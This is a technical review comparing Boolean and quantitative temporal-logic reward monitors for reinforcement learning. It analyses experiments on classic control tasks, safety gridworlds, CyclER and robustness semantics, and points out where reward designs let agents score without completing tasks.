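| Lunar Lander | quantitative version replaces leg contact (20) with a soft landing (50) | Boolean or graded |
| Taxi | different temporal operators, and an extra penalty in the quantitative version | Boolean in both |
| Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking, Island Navigation | none | Boolean in both |
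| Conveyor Belt | quantitative version adds closeness to the vase | Boolean, or partly graded |
| Sokoban | "eventually at the goal" becomes "eventually always at the goal" | Boolean or graded |

The cart-pole experiment is the best test of graded predicates, because both monitors used the same formulas and weights and the Boolean predicates were reasonable. The formula "eventually always at the goal" had weight 2, and "always balanced" had weight 4. The Boolean predicates required the cart to be within 0.1 of position 2 and the pole to be within 0.209 radians (12 degrees) of vertical, while the graded predicates gave partial scores for position and angle. The quantitative agent scored 33.34% and the Boolean agent 30.92%.

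The gap may be small because the Boolean reward was not sparse in this task. It contributed 4 on every step until the pole fell. The hand-written reward, which did best, was also graded, because Adalat and Belardinelli had added a bonus for closeness to the goal.

None of these cart-pole scores is high, since a cart that stays at the centre of the track with its pole perfectly upright gets 50%. The score also has a loophole that lets a cart get well above 50% by driving off the right-hand end with its pole still up. The position score does not fall once the cart has passed the goal at 2, and an episode ends when the cart passes position 2.4, according to the Farama Foundation's *cart pole* documentation.

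The 27-point gap on the pendulum comes from Boolean predicates that are almost never true. "Upright" requires the cosine of the angle to equal exactly 1, and "stabilised" requires the third observation to equal exactly 1. Adalat and Belardinelli call this observation torque, but the Farama Foundation, which maintains the environment, lists it as angular velocity. A pendulum at rest has an angular velocity of 0, so the Boolean formula requires the pendulum to be upright and moving.

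The Boolean agent therefore received −1 on almost every step, whatever it did, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Its score of 45.03% is lower than the 50% that a pendulum gets for hanging still. A Boolean predicate with a tolerance, such as "within 10 degrees of upright", would have made this a useful comparison.

The walker's Boolean predicates have a similar problem. "Upright" requires a score of at least 0.99, or a tilt of at most 0.004 radians (about a quarter of a degree). The "smooth" predicate fails in both versions. Its score is highest at a horizontal speed reading of 0.12 and reaches 0 at readings below 0.02, so a walker that starts from rest scores 0, and "always smooth" stays at 0 for the rest of the episode. "Always smooth" is also a safety formula, so if the code applies the safety rule as described, neither agent could earn anything after the first step, and the seven-point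 gap must have another cause.

### Why the Acrobot gap is hard to attribute to grading

Acrobot has by far the largest gap, 94.77% against 4.84%. The quantitative agent had a second formula that rewarded upward speed, and this formula probably accounts for much of its early progress. The height of the arm's tip runs from −2, when the arm hangs down, to the target at 1, but the graded predicate treats every height below 0 as 0, so only the speed formula rewards progress during the first two thirds of the climb.

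The Boolean agent's failure is even harder to explain by a lack of grading, because the original reward is almost the same as the Boolean one. The Farama Foundation describes the original as −1 for each step until the tip reaches the target, and 0 for the step that reaches it. The Boolean monitor also gives −1 per step, plus 10 at the target. The two rewards are therefore identical until an agent first succeeds, after which the Boolean reward favours success more strongly.

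Yet the agent with the original reward scored 99.07%. Even a faulty goal predicate that never became true would not explain the difference, because reaching the target would still end the episode and stop the −1 penalties. The most likely explanation is some other difference in the code or settings. The Acrobot result therefore cannot show that Boolean semantics makes the task too hard.

### Mountain Car, Taxi and Lunar Lander

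The three Mountain Car agents scored between 37% and 42%, which look like the scores of cars that never climb the hill. The position score rises from 0% at position −1.2 to 100% at the flag (position 0.5). According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation, the car starts between −0.6 and −0.4, so a car that never moves scores about 41% on average.

The quantitative monitor also discourages the car from reaching the flag. The formula "eventually at the flag" has weight 50 and keeps its best score so far, and the monitor outputs the weighted score on every step. Suppose the car gets 95% of the way on step 120 of a 200-step episode and then rolls back. The formula contributes 47.5 on each of the remaining 80 steps, or 3,800 in total. If the car instead reaches the flag on the next step, the episode ends and the car receives at most 75, including the speed bonus.

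Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward avoids this incentive because it is the change in the score, so an agent cannot be rewarded twice for the same progress. The Boolean monitor also avoids it, since it gives no reward for the position of a car that has not reached the flag. Acrobot's quantitative monitor has the same flaw as Mountain Car's, but the agents there still scored 95%, perhaps because an arm that swings almost to the target usually passes it on the next swing.

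In Taxi, the six-point gap comes from the two monitors using different formulas. One formula penalises trying to drop off a passenger when the taxi is empty. The Boolean version puts this condition under "always", so the formula is true only if the agent makes the mistake on every step. The quantitative version uses "eventually always", which applies the penalty on each step where the mistake occurs.

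The safety rule makes the difference larger. "Always dropping off a passenger who isn't there" contains no "eventually", so the software would class it as a safety formula. The agent violates it by doing anything else, and the monitor then blocks all later reward. The Boolean specification for Lunar Lander has the same fault, because it attaches a penalty to "always outside the viewport", which the lander violates when it enters the viewport, as it must to land. If the code follows the published rule, the Boolean agents could not earn a reward for delivering a passenger or landing. The quantitative versions avoid this problem because they contain "eventually".

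### Gaps between identical rewards

In Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Island Navigation, both monitors used the same formulas with Boolean predicates. When every predicate is 0 or 1, the minimum is the same as "and" and the maximum is the same as "or", so the quantitative and Boolean rewards should be equal on every step, and graded rewards cannot explain any difference between the agents.

In Frozen Lake, the quantitative agent scored 58.96% and the Boolean agent 62.16%, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.10 points. This contradicts the claim that a quantitative monitor never does worse. However, it isn't evidence against graded rewards, because neither agent received them in this test. Something else in the two set-ups differed, possibly the monitor states in the policy's input.

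Frozen Lake therefore gives an idea of how large a gap can arise in these experiments when the rewards should be the same. The quantitative agent's leads in Sokoban (1.2 points) and Conveyor Belt (1.6 points) are smaller than that gap. The 2.4-point gap in cart-pole is also smaller, but the comparison is looser because that agent used a different learning algorithm.

Adalat and Belardinelli chose Boolean predicates for these grids because distances did not help. The simplest distance on a grid is the Manhattan distance, which counts rows and columns and ignores obstacles. In Cliff Walking, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is 11 cells away in the bottom right corner, and the cliff fills the cells between them. The only safe way forward is up, which increases the distance to 12. An agent that tries to reduce the distance steps right instead, which brings it to 10 but takes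 the agent off the cliff.

The length of the shortest walkable path corrects this, since it falls from 13 at the start to 12 after a step up. Adalat and Belardinelli also considered this measure and found it gave the quantitative monitor no advantage, probably because the grid is so small that an agent finds the route easily anyway. Computing it also requires a map of the obstacles, which a designer may not have in a larger environment.

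The researchers measured completion in Cliff Walking by the walkable distance, with a score of 0 for ending in the cliff. They say that a fall ends the episode, but the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* documentation lists only reaching the goal as an ending. If falls did not end the episode, an agent could fall several times and still receive the full score.

### What the safety gridworlds reveal about side effects

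The last three environments in the results table are tests for unsafe behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced Island Navigation and Sokoban, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task with the vase on a conveyor belt. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. Adalat and Belardinelli report only their own completion score, not how often the robot entered the water, trapped the box or let the vase break. The results therefore contain little direct evidence about side effects.

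In Island Navigation, a robot has to reach a goal without ever entering the water, even while it is learning. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents that solved the task, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. An episode that ends in the water gets a completion score of 0, so the score gives an upper limit on how many episodes end that way. That limit is 3.2% of episodes (64 out of 2,000) with the original reward and about 23% with the two monitors.

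The true number may be much lower, because under both monitors the robot gets more reward for staying dry than for reaching the goal. "Never in the water" has weight 100, "eventually at the goal" has weight 50, and each step subtracts 1. A robot on dry land receives 99 per step, while reaching the goal gives 149 and ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Adalat and Belardinelli used, staying on land yields a return of about 990, more than six times the reward for finishing.

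The scores fit this explanation. A robot that ends an episode on land, three cells from the goal, gets 75%, and the two monitors averaged 76.37% and 76.72%. The same average could also come from robots that usually reach the goal and sometimes drown. Separate counts of how often the robots reached the goal and how often they drowned would have shown which happened. The original reward pays 50 at the goal and −1 per step, so it gives the robot no reason to wait.

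Sokoban is a more direct test of side effects. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for both routes.

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
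| pushes the box sideways | 43 | 43 |
| pushes the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |

The original reward is 2 points higher for the harmful route because the safe route takes two extra steps. The two agents that Leike and colleagues trained ignored whether the box could be moved back. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that a Q-learning agent without a penalty for side effects took the harmful route.

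Adalat and Belardinelli added the formula "never a wall penalty". The graded predicate is 1 for a box in a corner, 0.5 for a box against one wall and 0 otherwise. These values are proportional to the penalties of 10 and 5 in the hidden performance function. The experiment can therefore test whether an agent obeys a rule against a known side effect, but not whether either kind of reward prevents a side effect that the designer forgot. Leike and colleagues warn that training an agent by "peeking" at the performance function would not be progress.

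Grading could still help in this environment. Adalat and Belardinelli note that the agent has to move the box into a less than ideal position to get past, which suggests that even the safe route leaves the box against a wall. The Boolean predicate has the same value against one wall as in a corner, so both routes violate the safety formula and lose all later reward, including the reward for the goal. Under the graded predicate, the safe route keeps half of the safety score and only the corner triggers the safety rule. A Boolean predicate that was true only in corners would also distinguish the two routes.

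It is unclear whether the quantitative agent took the safe route more often. The agents scored 50.23% with the original reward, 52.00% with the Boolean monitor and 53.15% with the quantitative one, but Adalat and Belardinelli do not give the formula for this score. If it weights the goal and the box equally, as the cart-pole score does for position and balance, an agent that reaches the goal but traps the box gets 50%, and an agent that never touches the box gets at least 50%. Both monitors also encourage the agent not to finish, since they give a reward of up to 100 per step while the box is clear of the walls.

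On Conveyor Belt, both monitors did much worse than the original reward, scoring 27.10% and 28.70% against 60.96%. The agent has four or five steps to push a vase off a moving belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The original reward is 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Adalat and Belardinelli blame the short time limit for the difficulty, but the agent with the original reward had the same limit.

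The monitors' rewards for an unbroken vase may have slowed learning. "Never broken" has weight 100 and gives a reward on every step until the vase breaks, so the agent receives several hundred points even in an episode where it does nothing useful. With a learning rate of 0.01, each experience corrects only 1% of the error in an estimate. The agent therefore has to repeat a newly discovered rescue many times before the rescue's estimated value exceeds that of the familiar, useless actions. Under the original reward, those actions are worth exactly 0, so the agent prefers the rescue after performing it once.

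The quantitative monitor adds a graded predicate for closeness to the vase, scored as 1 − distance/12. One of its formulas combines this predicate with "the vase is off the belt" using "or", which takes the larger of the two scores. Standing next to the vase therefore scores 0.92, almost as much as saving it, until the vase breaks and the safety rule blocks the reward.

The original reward also gives the agent no incentive to undo the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on it for 10,000 episodes, and in the last 100 the agent achieved 98% of the best possible performance, which requires moving the vase off the belt and leaving it there. In their experiments, agents put the vase back only when the researchers added certain penalties for changing the environment. One such penalty compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Since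 the vase would have broken, the agent could collect its 50 points and then reduce the penalty by returning the vase to the belt.

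## Can quantitative reward rise while the task stays undone?

The published Mountain Car scores do not show whether any car learned to stop just short of the flag for the higher reward. Tasks that an agent must repeat forever provide a clearer case. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues introduced a reward called CyclER for such tasks in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2024), and published a revised version of the paper as *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2025). In the revised experiments, agents trained on robustness never completed one round of the task in either environment where they were tested, although Shah and colleagues report that these agents optimised their rewards. Agents with a plain Boolean reward also failed when a second reward was available, but for a different reason.

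### Rewarding a task that never ends

In FlatWorld, one of the environments, an agent moves around a plane with coloured regions. It must repeatedly visit the red, green and yellow regions in that order and never enter the blue one. The automaton for this task tracks which region the agent must visit next. When the agent reaches yellow, the automaton enters an accepting state, and the next region is red again. To pass through an accepting state infinitely often, the automaton must keep repeating an accepting cycle, a loop of transitions that starts and ends at the same accepting state.

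Training episodes are finite, so Shah and colleagues use a substitute. The unshaped Boolean reward is 1 on each step that puts the automaton in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. They discount it by the number of accepting visits so far instead of by time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first visit is worth 0.99 and the second about 0.98, however long the agent takes. Under ordinary discounting, a visit on step 600 would be worth only 0.002, so an agent would gain little by attempting a slow task.

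The agents also receive a second reward that has nothing to do with the formula. In FlatWorld it comes from purple bonus regions scattered over the plane. Shah and colleagues want the policy that collects the most of this second reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. They train on the sum

second reward + λ × task reward

and prove that a large enough λ gives the right policy, provided that there is a gap between the best task reward and the next best. Since nobody knows the size of this gap in advance, they tune λ by experiment.

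### Partial credit for transitions

Because the Boolean reward is sparse, CyclER also rewards each transition on a route to the accepting state. If the route has n transitions, the reward for each is 1/n.

An automaton usually has several such routes, and some are impossible to follow. FlatWorld's automaton has a shortcut for an agent that is in the green and yellow regions at the same time, but these regions do not overlap. Suppose an agent visits red and green and then runs out of time. It has completed two of the three transitions on the ordinary route, for a total of 2/3, and one of the two on the shortcut, for a total of 1/2. CyclER calculates both totals after the episode and uses the higher one, so the impossible route does not affect the reward here.

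Partial credit could also let the agent earn reward indefinitely without finishing the task. Shah and colleagues describe an automaton with an accepting cycle through states 3, 1 and 2, where 3 is the accepting state, and a side loop through 1, 2 and 0. An agent that stayed in the side loop would repeat the transition from 1 to 2 forever and never reach state 3. CyclER therefore rewards each transition only once between visits to the accepting state.

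This version of CyclER is still Boolean, because every credit depends on whether a transition has happened. Shah and colleagues prove that maximising this reward comes close to maximising the satisfaction probability when the discount factor is close to 1. The error depends on how many rounds a trajectory can complete before it fails permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at most two rounds, the error is about 0.03.

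The quantitative version adds a reward for approaching the next transition. If the agent has to reach red next, each step that does not reach it earns the change in the robustness of "at red", divided by the number of transitions in the route. As with Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward, an agent gains nothing by going back and forth. This robustness depends only on the current state, because a transition's condition contains no temporal operators. The proof counts only rewards for completed transitions, so it does not cover this version.

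### Accepting visits in three environments

The revised experiments used three environments, each with five random seeds, and trained all agents with PPO.

| Environment | Task to repeat forever | Must never touch | Steps per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld | visit red, green and yellow in order | the blue region | 120 |
| ZonesEnv | visit blue, purple, red and green in any order | nothing | 700 |
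| ButtonsEnv | press buttons 1 and 2 in any order | moving obstacles called gremlins | 750 |

Shah and colleagues compared the quantitative version of CyclER with TLTL, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's method (BHNR) and LCER in ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv, where a simulated robot navigates with distance sensors. LCER, from an earlier paper by Voloshin, Verma and Yue, uses the unshaped Boolean reward and reuses each experience for other automaton states. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per episode.

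| Method | Task reward | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | transitions, plus progress towards the next one | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| TLTL | robustness of the episode | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BHNR | robustness over a window | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER | accepting visits only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When Shah and colleagues removed the second reward, LCER averaged 0.6 visits in ButtonsEnv. Both robustness methods did worse, but the comparison is uneven because their agents still had the second reward to distract them.

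An accepting visit also doesn't show that the agent satisfied the formula. A robot that presses both buttons and then hits a gremlin has made one accepting visit but violated the formula. In FlatWorld, one LCER agent trained without the second reward completed the circuit once, then turned back and made no clear progress towards another round.

Shah and colleagues state in the text that the robustness agents optimised their rewards, but they plot the shaped reward only for CyclER, so the evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that the agents failed the task. CyclER's shaped reward rises early in training and its accepting visits rise slightly later, as one would hope with partial credit.

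### Why robustness and acceptance separate

The robustness rules explain how an agent could improve its score without doing the task. "Always eventually at button 1" means that from every step onwards, the robot will be at button 1 at some point. "Eventually" takes the maximum over the remaining steps, so its value can't rise as the episode goes on and is lowest at the last step, where only the current position counts. "Always" takes the minimum over all steps, so the robustness of the whole formula depends only on where the robot is when the episode ends.

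In ButtonsEnv, the score of "at button 1" is minus the distance to it, with a maximum of 0. For the two buttons together, the robustness is minus the distance from the robot's final position to the farther button. It is highest when the robot finishes halfway between them.

Suppose the buttons are at positions 0 and 6 on a track and three robots start at position 1. The table shows CyclER's reward assuming a route to button 1 and then button 2, with distances divided by 6 and no discounting.

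| Robot | Positions | Rounds completed | Robustness | CyclER, quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| parks in the middle | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | −3 | −0.17 |
| goes back and forth | 1, 0, 3, 6, 3, 0 | 1 | −6 | 2 |

The robot that does the task has the lowest robustness of the three. Parking in the middle raises the score from −5 to −3, even though the robot presses no buttons. CyclER gives the working robot 0.5 for each of its three button presses and 0.25 for each of the two steps that bring it halfway to the next button.

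The safety condition has no effect on the robustness either, so hitting a gremlin does not lower it. With these distance functions, "never at a gremlin" scores 0 or more and the part about the buttons scores 0 or less, so the minimum is always the score for the buttons.

Shah and colleagues make a similar argument about FlatWorld. They describe a trajectory that makes progress on the task and stays out of the blue region, yet has lower robustness than one that visits none of the required regions and strays slightly into blue. Robustness also barely distinguishes an agent that completes one round from an agent that completes three. They argue that this happens because a finite trajectory provides no proper end point for judging an infinite task.

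A Boolean reward computed from the same finite trajectory would be useless too, because no robot can be at both buttons on the last step, so every episode would score 0. The result is therefore weaker evidence against graded rewards than it first appears. LCER avoids the problem by counting accepting visits, and CyclER by measuring distance to one transition at a time.

A time limit in the formula also helps. If the robots on the track had to visit both buttons within any four consecutive steps, the working robot would score 0, the best possible, and the parked robot would still score −3. The repeating tasks of Aksaray and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues had such limits, and robustness was the better reward there. Repetition alone does not make robustness a bad reward.

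TLTL and BHNR were not designed for endless repetition, so the experiment used them outside their intended range. Endless repetition is still difficult for newer methods. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) breaks a formula into subgoals with chosen deadlines and gives a dense reward for each, but it leaves out "always eventually" formulas, which would need a separate deadline variable for every instant that "always" covers.

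Shah and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that the robustness methods failed because raw robustness was mostly negative in their environments. When they rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, neither method learned the task any better, although both optimised the second reward more easily. The weight λ is harder to rule out as an explanation. In ButtonsEnv, it was 100 for CyclER, 1,000 for LCER, 10 for TLTL and 1 for BHNR. TLTL's rescaled reward arrives once per episode, so with a weight of 10 it can add at most 10. If the bonus regions offered much more than that, the TLTL agents may have neglected the task for the same reason as the LCER agents. Shah and colleagues do not show what the TLTL agents did, so the parked robot is only a prediction from the formula.

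### A misleading reward and an ignored one

If an agent's reward is higher for parking than for pressing buttons, more training would not help, and a better learning algorithm would only find the parking place sooner. LCER's reward is higher for completing the task than for leaving it undone, but the agent fails because it never discovers this.

The 2024 experiments show the difference because their results also include how much of the second reward each agent collected. They used an earlier version of the button task, with 600-step episodes, and a FlatWorld task in which the agent could visit the three regions in any order. The averages come from ten training runs in FlatWorld and five on the button task.

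| Method | FlatWorld: visits | FlatWorld: second reward | Buttons: visits | Buttons: second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER, quantitative | 0.56 | 6.1 | 0.42 | 23.4 |
| CyclER, Boolean | 0.27 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 100.3 |
| LCER, trained without the second reward | 0.13 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

On the button task, the LCER agent settled for the first reward it found, staying in the bonus regions and collecting about 100. One accepting visit would have earned 300, the weight λ, which is about three times as much. The quantitative CyclER agent averaged 0.42 visits, worth about 125, and collected another 23 from the bonus regions. Its total of about 148 was higher than the LCER agent's, even though the LCER agent was trained to maximise that same sum.

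Distraction by the second reward only partly explains LCER's failures. When trained without that reward, LCER still did not press both buttons and rarely completed the FlatWorld task. It succeeded consistently on an easier FlatWorld task with two regions instead of three and no second reward, though CyclER learned that task faster and made more accepting visits. An unshaped Boolean reward can therefore work if the agent completes the task by chance often enough to learn from it.

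### Grading inside CyclER

The revised experiments used the Boolean version of CyclER in FlatWorld and the quantitative version elsewhere, so they cannot show how much the distances contributed. The 2024 experiments compared the two versions in the same environment, and this comparison is one of the cleaner tests of grading available. Both versions had the same formula, automaton, learning algorithm and λ, and gave the same credit for completed transitions, but only the quantitative version also rewarded getting closer to completing one.

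The quantitative version made about twice as many accepting visits as the Boolean version in FlatWorld. On the button task, the Boolean version made none. It often learned to press one of the two buttons and never the other. SPECTRL's depth credit seemed likely to have the same weakness. A robot with distance sensors in a walled arena may press the first button fairly often but seldom go on to press the second.

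The result also shows that reward can rise under a Boolean scheme without the agent completing the task. An agent that presses one button earns half the credit for a round and keeps it even if it never presses the second. Unlike the robustness of the whole formula, this reward would still be higher if the agent finished.

Neither version was reliable in 2024. An average of 0.56 visits is about one round every two episodes, and the table does not include the variation between training runs. The revised paper's higher figures come from different tasks and longer episodes, so they do not show how much the method itself improved.

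### Safe agents that never reach the target

Agents trained on robustness rewards have also failed on tasks that end, where the argument about the last step does not apply. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, split each task into safety requirements, one target and comfort requirements such as smooth steering. They trained agents with soft actor-critic, using ten random seeds, and tested the policies in 50 random episodes.

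Their own method, HPRS, scores each requirement separately. Safety scores are Boolean, while target and comfort scores are graded. HPRS multiplies the target's score by the safety scores, so an agent gets no credit for approaching the target while violating a safety requirement. At each step, the agent receives the change in the total, plus 1 if it is at the target. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of episodes that were safe, followed by the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

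| Task | TLTL | BHNR | Equal-weight sum | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive a lap | 38 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 99 / 69 | 97 / 73 |
| follow another car | 94 / 12 | 31 / 0 | 74 / 73 | 100 / 99 |
| land a spacecraft beside an obstacle | 92 / 0 | 51 / 49 | 91 / 91 | 91 / 91 |
| walk on flat ground | 96 / 45 | 21 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 96 / 96 |
| walk over holes and obstacles | 98 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 7 / 3 | 85 / 85 |

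On the landing task and the harder walking task, the TLTL agents were almost always safe but never reached the target. They would have scored very well if only safety had been measured. Berducci and colleagues call such policies over-conservative and attribute them to the way robustness combines requirements. They argue that one dominant requirement can hide the others, even after normalisation.

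Combining scores with a minimum could cause this. Suppose a lander hovers safely with a target score of −0.6. It then tries to land and gets close enough for a target score of −0.1, but clips the obstacle, which scores −1. The total falls from −0.6 to −1, although the lander has learned something useful about reaching the pad. Unless it finds a safe approach, hovering still scores higher. A weighted sum would have rewarded it for getting closer to the pad.

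The comparison with the equal-weight sum suggests that the problem comes more from how the scores are combined than from using graded scores. On the landing task, the sum raised the success rate from 0% to 91%. But on the harder walking task, agents trained with the sum fell over in most episodes, so adding scores does not always work. HPRS, which mixes Boolean and graded scores, did well on all five tasks.

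Some newer systems limit the problem by not using the robustness of the whole task as the main reward at each step. *Video2STL* (2026) evaluates short formulas over the most recent steps, maps each score to between −1 and 1, and averages them, so progress on the other formulas still raises the reward when one scores badly.

Berducci and colleagues show that training on robustness can produce agents that ignore the target. They do not plot the rewards that the TLTL agents trained on, so their results do not show whether robustness kept rising while the agents ignored the target. They also did not train an agent on the sparse Boolean reward alone. That reward might have failed too, since they describe it as completely ineffective on complex tasks.

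The signal temporal logic experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues have a similar gap. Their baselines received robustness at every step, along with either a record of past positions or a recurrent network to remember them. The simpler task was to move a cart or robot arm to one side and then the other without going too far. Adding a rule that it must return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit made the baselines perform much worse, while both versions of the reward machine still satisfied the formula almost every time.

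The baselines generally had lower robustness and lower satisfaction rates, which suggests ordinary failure to learn, but their reward could have risen without satisfaction and the graphs would not show it. Bozkurt and colleagues replaced every negative robustness score with zero before averaging, so an agent that improved from −5 to −1 without ever satisfying the formula would appear as a flat line at zero. The agents also trained on the sum of robustness over all steps, which is not graphed.

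## Does it matter which quantitative semantics is used?

On the landing task of Berducci and colleagues, an equal-weight sum worked far better as a reward than the robustness of the whole task, although both were graded. Most comparisons with a Boolean reward include only one quantitative reward, usually built from minimums and maximums, so their results may depend on which quantitative reward was used.

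### How the minimum hides progress

Suppose a robot has to visit two places, A and B, in one episode. Each place gets a score between −1 and 1 based on the robot's closest approach, and the score is positive if the robot got there. The robustness of the task is the smaller of the two scores.

*Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) uses an alternative called arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness. If any part of the task fails, AGM counts the positive scores as 0 and takes the arithmetic mean. If every part succeeds, it adds 1 to each score, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1.

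| Trajectory | Score for A | Score for B | Minimum | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far from both | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| close to A | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| reaches A | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| reaches A, close to B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| reaches both | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The minimum is −0.5 both for a robot that stays far from both places and for one that reaches only A, so an agent trained on it gets no extra reward for learning half the task. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the "shadowing problem" in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. The problem is worst when several parts have equally low scores, because the minimum then rises only if all of them improve together. If a random change in behaviour is equally likely to help or harm each part, independently of the others, it helps both of two parts a quarter of the time, but all of ten parts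 only about once in a thousand tries.

The minimum hides progress over time in the same way. In Ahmad's example, a robot has to stay more than 1 unit from an obstacle. One trajectory keeps a distance of 1.01 on every step, and another keeps a distance of 5 except for one step at 1.01. Both have a robustness of 0.01, although the second is much safer on all but one step.

AGM distinguishes these two trajectories, but when the robot fails, averaging can make one deep collision score better than many slight ones. In a 100-step episode, a robot that hits the obstacle once, to a depth of 0.5, has an AGM score of −0.005. A robot that grazes the obstacle by 0.01 on every step scores −0.01. The minimum gives −0.5 and −0.01, which reverses the ranking. A designer who worries about the severity of the worst collision would prefer the minimum here.

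### Properties that conflict

Varnai and Dimarogonas listed six properties that a rule for "and" should have for an agent to learn from it. The rules for "always", "or" and "eventually" follow from the rule for "and".

| Property | Meaning | Minimum | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| soundness | the sign of the score shows whether the formula holds | yes | yes |
| idempotence and commutativity | equal scores combine to the same score, and order is irrelevant | yes | yes |
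| weak smoothness | the score never jumps, and its slope changes abruptly only where parts tie for worst | yes | no |
| shadow-lifting | if all parts are equal, improving any one of them raises the score | no | yes |
| boundedness | the score lies between those of the worst and best parts | yes | yes |
| scale invariance | doubling every part's score doubles the total | yes | no |

The minimum meets Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition of weak smoothness, because its slope changes only at ties, although they mark it as failing. AGM does fail the definition. If A scores 0.3 and B scores exactly 0, the AGM score is 0, but the slightest improvement in B makes it jump to 0.14.

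They also prove that no rule can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose B has a positive score and A's score passes through 0. A sound rule's combined score must change sign there, so if the rule is continuous, the combined score must be 0 at that point. The same holds with A and B swapped. So when both scores are 0, raising only one leaves the combined score at 0. Under a smooth rule, a small change in both scores has roughly the sum of their separate effects, so raising both to 0.01 should also have almost no effect. But idempotence requires the combined score to be 0.01.

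Their own measure has all six properties in the table and gives up smoothness only at certain points. It is a weighted average in which parts count for less the further they are above the worst one. If m is the lowest score and gᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m, the total is

Σ m · exp(gᵢ) · exp(νgᵢ) / Σ exp(νgᵢ) if m is negative

Σ ρᵢ · exp(−νgᵢ) / Σ exp(−νgᵢ) if m is positive

and 0 if m is 0. The larger the parameter ν, the closer the result is to the minimum.

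With ν = 3, the robot far from both places scores −0.5 and the robot close to A scores −0.48. The robot that reaches A scores −0.497, so it loses most of what it gained by getting close. Any measure with the six properties must have some drop like this. Shadow-lifting requires the combined score to rise when A's score begins to improve, but Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that the combined score must return to B's score as A's grows without limit. With two parts and ν = 3, the measure never rises more than about 8% above a negative minimum, so both the drop and the credit for partial progress are small.

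### A measure that learned faster but failed more often

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the three measures on a simulated robot that had 10 seconds to move between two small circular regions, visiting each at least once every 4 seconds, while using little energy. The learning algorithm tried random variations of the controller and shifted it towards those that scored best on an objective that included a penalty for negative robustness. In some runs, a second controller guided the robot towards the regions on schedule. The table shows how many of 25 runs found a solution that the robot was fast enough to carry out.

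| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| new measure | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In the successful runs, the new measure led to a satisfying trajectory 20–25% sooner than the minimum did. That figure excludes failed runs, which matter most without a guiding controller. In that setting, the new measure succeeded in 15 of 25 runs and the minimum in 21. The difference may be due to chance, but a designer without a guiding controller has little reason to switch to the new measure based on this evidence.

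AGM did worst at every level of guidance, even though it gives the most credit for partial progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that this credit drew the search towards plans that the robot was too slow to complete, and that the learning algorithm handled the jumps in AGM's values poorly. The experiment covers one simple task and has no Boolean reward.

### Giving up the sign property

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, kept smoothness and gave up soundness. Their semantics, called SSS (smoothened-summation-subtraction), scores a conjunction of n parts as

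(Σρᵢ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

where δ is the gap between the best and worst parts, and erf is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The result is the average minus a penalty for uneven scores. "Always" applies the same formula to time steps, while "or" and "eventually" add the second term instead of subtracting it. Singh and Saha set μ to 0.3, which makes the penalty small when the parts are close together.

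| Trajectory | Minimum | Varnai and Dimarogonas | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| far from both | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| close to A | −0.5 | −0.48 | −0.33 |
| reaches A | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| reaches A, close to B | −0.1 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| reaches both | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

SSS gives much more credit for progress on A, but the robot that misses B gets a positive score. SSS can also rank a failure above a success. If A scores 0.9 and B scores −0.1, the overall score is 0.24, while a robot that reaches both places with a margin of 0.1 scores 0.1. Under the minimum, AGM, and Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure, every success scores higher than every failure.

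Log-sum-exp (LSE), the smooth approximation that Aksaray and colleagues used, is also unsound, but it errs in the other direction for "and". With β = 1, two parts that each succeed with a margin of 0.01 combine to −0.68.

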